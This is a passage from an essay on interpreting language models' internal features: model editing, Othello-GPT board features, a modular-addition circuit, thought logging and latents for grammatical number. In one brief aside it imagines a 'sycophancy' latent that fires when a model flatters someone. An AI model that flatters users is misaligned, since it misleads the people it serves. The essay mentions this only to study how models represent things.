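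On this view, a feature counts as evidence only if changing it changes the conclusions that depend on it and no others. If removing a latent that fires on the word "larger" made no difference to any comparison, the latent wouldn't count as evidence, however reliably it fired.

Chalmers describes an experiment that shows how demanding this standard is. Researchers altered a middle layer of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which follows from the new location. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is, and the researchers could discover this only by testing inferences they hadn't used to make the edit. They edited weights rather than a latent, but the same problem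 could arise with latents.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of representations could be coherent, and coherence alone doesn't determine which one fits our world. But they accept that structure can help, because relations between words partly follow relations between things. In one study they describe, researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for some colour words, and it gave good codes for words whose codes the researchers had withheld. In another test, it learned words for directions on a grid drawn in text characters and could still apply them when the grid was rotated. Both tests measured only the model's answers, so they don't show which features produced them.

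### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a photograph of a bridge and the bridge's name. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it connects features into facts and keeps those facts up to date. It has *principled understanding* if it handles many cases with one mechanism instead of memorising each one. A model may have all three and still use crude shortcuts elsewhere.

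At the conceptual level, a feature should fire on a thing in its various forms and on nothing else, and the model should use the feature to produce its behaviour concerning that thing. Beckmann and Queloz think the Golden Gate latent meets both conditions because steering with it made Claude claim to be the bridge. Their judgement is generous, since researchers had to hold the latent at ten times its normal maximum to get this result.

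Othello-GPT provides better evidence for the second level. When researchers edited its activations to change the colour of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. At this level, a feature has to change as the situation changes, and later computation has to depend on its current value. Even in Othello-GPT, this dependence seemed to weaken in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Studying only the middle of games would therefore have led researchers to overestimate how much the board features explain.

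The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a one-layer transformer that researchers trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. It first memorised the training sums and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it had learned to place the numbers on circles. To add a and b, it in effect gives each possible answer c the score

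score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five values, which set how quickly the numbers go round each circle. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. For 55 + 71, a circle with k = 1 gives 13 a score of 1, but it also gives 12 and 14 a score of 0.998. A circle with k = 20 would give 12 and 14 only 0.44, but it would give 30 a score of 0.998. Adding the two circles gives 2 for 13, 1.44 for 12 and 14, and 1.58 for 30, so the right answer stands out.

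At this level, the features that represent 55 and 71 must also belong to a mechanism that gives the right answer for pairs the model has never seen. The formula covers all 12,769 pairs, so someone who knows it can predict the answer to an untried sum. Few accounts in features come this close to explaining behaviour on new inputs, but the task is tiny and has a fixed set of possible inputs.

Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding *crystallised*, because the mechanism stops changing when training ends. They contrast it with *fluid* understanding, the ability to work out a new principle from examples in a prompt. High scores on puzzles that require fluid understanding would show that a model has it, but not which features the model uses.

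### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers argues that a list of concepts isn't enough to explain what a system does. We usually explain people's actions by their *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. He proposes *thought logging*, which would record a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might include its goal of winning and its probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win.

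An autoencoder run on every token would produce a log of active features. Some of these features might not be concepts. For example, a "sycophancy" latent could fire whenever a model flatters someone, whether or not the model represents the idea of sycophancy. A log that listed "kill" and "humans" also wouldn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

A latent for negation might solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". If we add up one direction for each concept, we get

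dog + bite + man = man + bite + dog

so the total is the same for both sentences. Any unordered list of the active concepts also loses who bit whom. Adding separate latents for "biter" and "bitten" wouldn't help, because both would fire for both sentences.

One reply is that a feature can join a concept to a role, as in "dog as biter". With two roles, biter and bitten, 1,000 kinds of creature would need 2,000 latents, compared with about a million for every ordered pair. But a dictionary trained on ordinary text might have a latent for "dog as biter" and none for "teapot as biter", so it would be least able to describe the strangest sentences.

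Another reply is that position and attention carry the order, so a log kept token by token would show whether "dog" came before "man". But order isn't the same as role, since in "the dog was bitten by the man" the dog comes first and the man does the biting. A person reading the log would work out the roles from their own knowledge of English, so the log wouldn't explain how the model works them out.

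These models also compute each token's vector without using later tokens, so the vector for "dog" is the same in "the dog bit the man" and "the dog was bitten by the man". The model has to compute the dog's role at a later token, using attention to bring in information from earlier ones. An explanation therefore has to include why the attention heads attend to those earlier tokens, which attribution graphs leave out.

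Chalmers also mentions a method by Feng and colleagues that recovers whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches names with countries that share values in a *binding subspace*, a part of the activation space whose values act as tags. In principle, such tags could link a name and a country that had never occurred together. But a shared tag doesn't show what role each item plays. This doesn't matter for Greg and Italy, where it's obvious which lives in the other. A shared tag on "dog" and "man", however, would show only that they belong to the same event. Chalmers considers the method promising but far from able to log arbitrary thoughts.

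A better test of roles would be to find the part of the activations that seems to encode them, swap it between the two nouns, and ask the model who was bitten. If the swap reversed the answer even for nouns and verbs that researchers hadn't used to find that part, the model would probably be using the same representation of roles across different sentences.

Identifying the right proposition would not settle the model's attitude to it. A model could represent the dog's biting the man as a fact, a supposition, an event in a story or a goal. Chalmers thinks latents might encode attitudes, but he doesn't find this obvious from published work. Any label such as "believes" would need testing in role play as well as ordinary question-answering, because the probe for factual answers in Gemma failed in role play.

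### Meaning as a place in a causal chain

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that latents encode roles. They trained autoencoders on the components of Pythia 70M and studied how the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after phrases like "the men in the park". They found latents for plural nouns, for a "plural matrix subject" (the plural subject of the main clause), and for producing a plural verb. Removing these from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and the opposite change made it produce plural verbs. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

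A latent for plural subjects could help distinguish "the dogs bit the man" from "the man bit the dogs". It shouldn't fire when both nouns are singular, as in our original pair. The latents for singular nouns and verbs had less effect than the plural ones, so Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular mainly as the absence of that mark. If they're right, a log of active latents leaves out information that later layers use here, namely that the plural latent is off.

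Solinsky and Pakhomov also propose that latents get their meaning from the causal chains they belong to, which run from the prompt to the output. This takes account of both what a latent correlates with and what it does, which Chalmers calls information and use. It also separates latents that someone who saw only the excerpts might give the same label. For example, only some of Pythia's latents for plural nouns affect the verb.

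However, a latent that doesn't affect the verb might still affect whether a later pronoun is "it" or "they". Its meaning would seem to depend on which outputs the researchers measured. The same feature can also have different effects in different models. In a version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered for a move were those that made it legal, while in a version trained on expert games, distant squares mattered too. On the causal account, a feature for a disc on one of those distant squares would mean something different in each version.

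New inputs cause a more serious problem, because a feature's causal role may differ from the one found on the studied inputs. For example, swapping the "Spanish" direction in Sonnet 4.5 changed which author the model named but not the language in which it continued a passage. If a feature's meaning is its causal role on the current input, its meaning changes whenever its effects do, and a label based on other inputs may no longer apply. Defining the meaning as the feature's role across all possible inputs keeps it fixed, but then nobody can be sure of it from a sample.

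A third option is to define meaning by the role the feature had in training, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. A board feature in Othello-GPT would then still represent a disc at the end of the game, even if the model mostly didn't use the feature. This seems the most sensible of the three because it allows for both stable meanings and mistakes. But it makes meaning less useful for prediction, because someone who knew what a feature meant would still have to find out whether the model was using it.

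Grammatical number would be a good test of whether a latent's causal role carries over to new words. Researchers could tell a model that the plural of "glorp" is "glorpen", then give it "The glorpen in the park". If the plural latents fired on "glorpen", and removing them changed the verb from "are" to "is", their role would extend to a word the model had just learned. If they stayed off and the model still wrote "are", it must have relied on something else, such as attention to the definition. In half of the prompts, researchers should make "glorpen" the singular and "glorp" the plural. If the plural latents fired on "glorpen" in those prompts too, they would be responding to its spelling.
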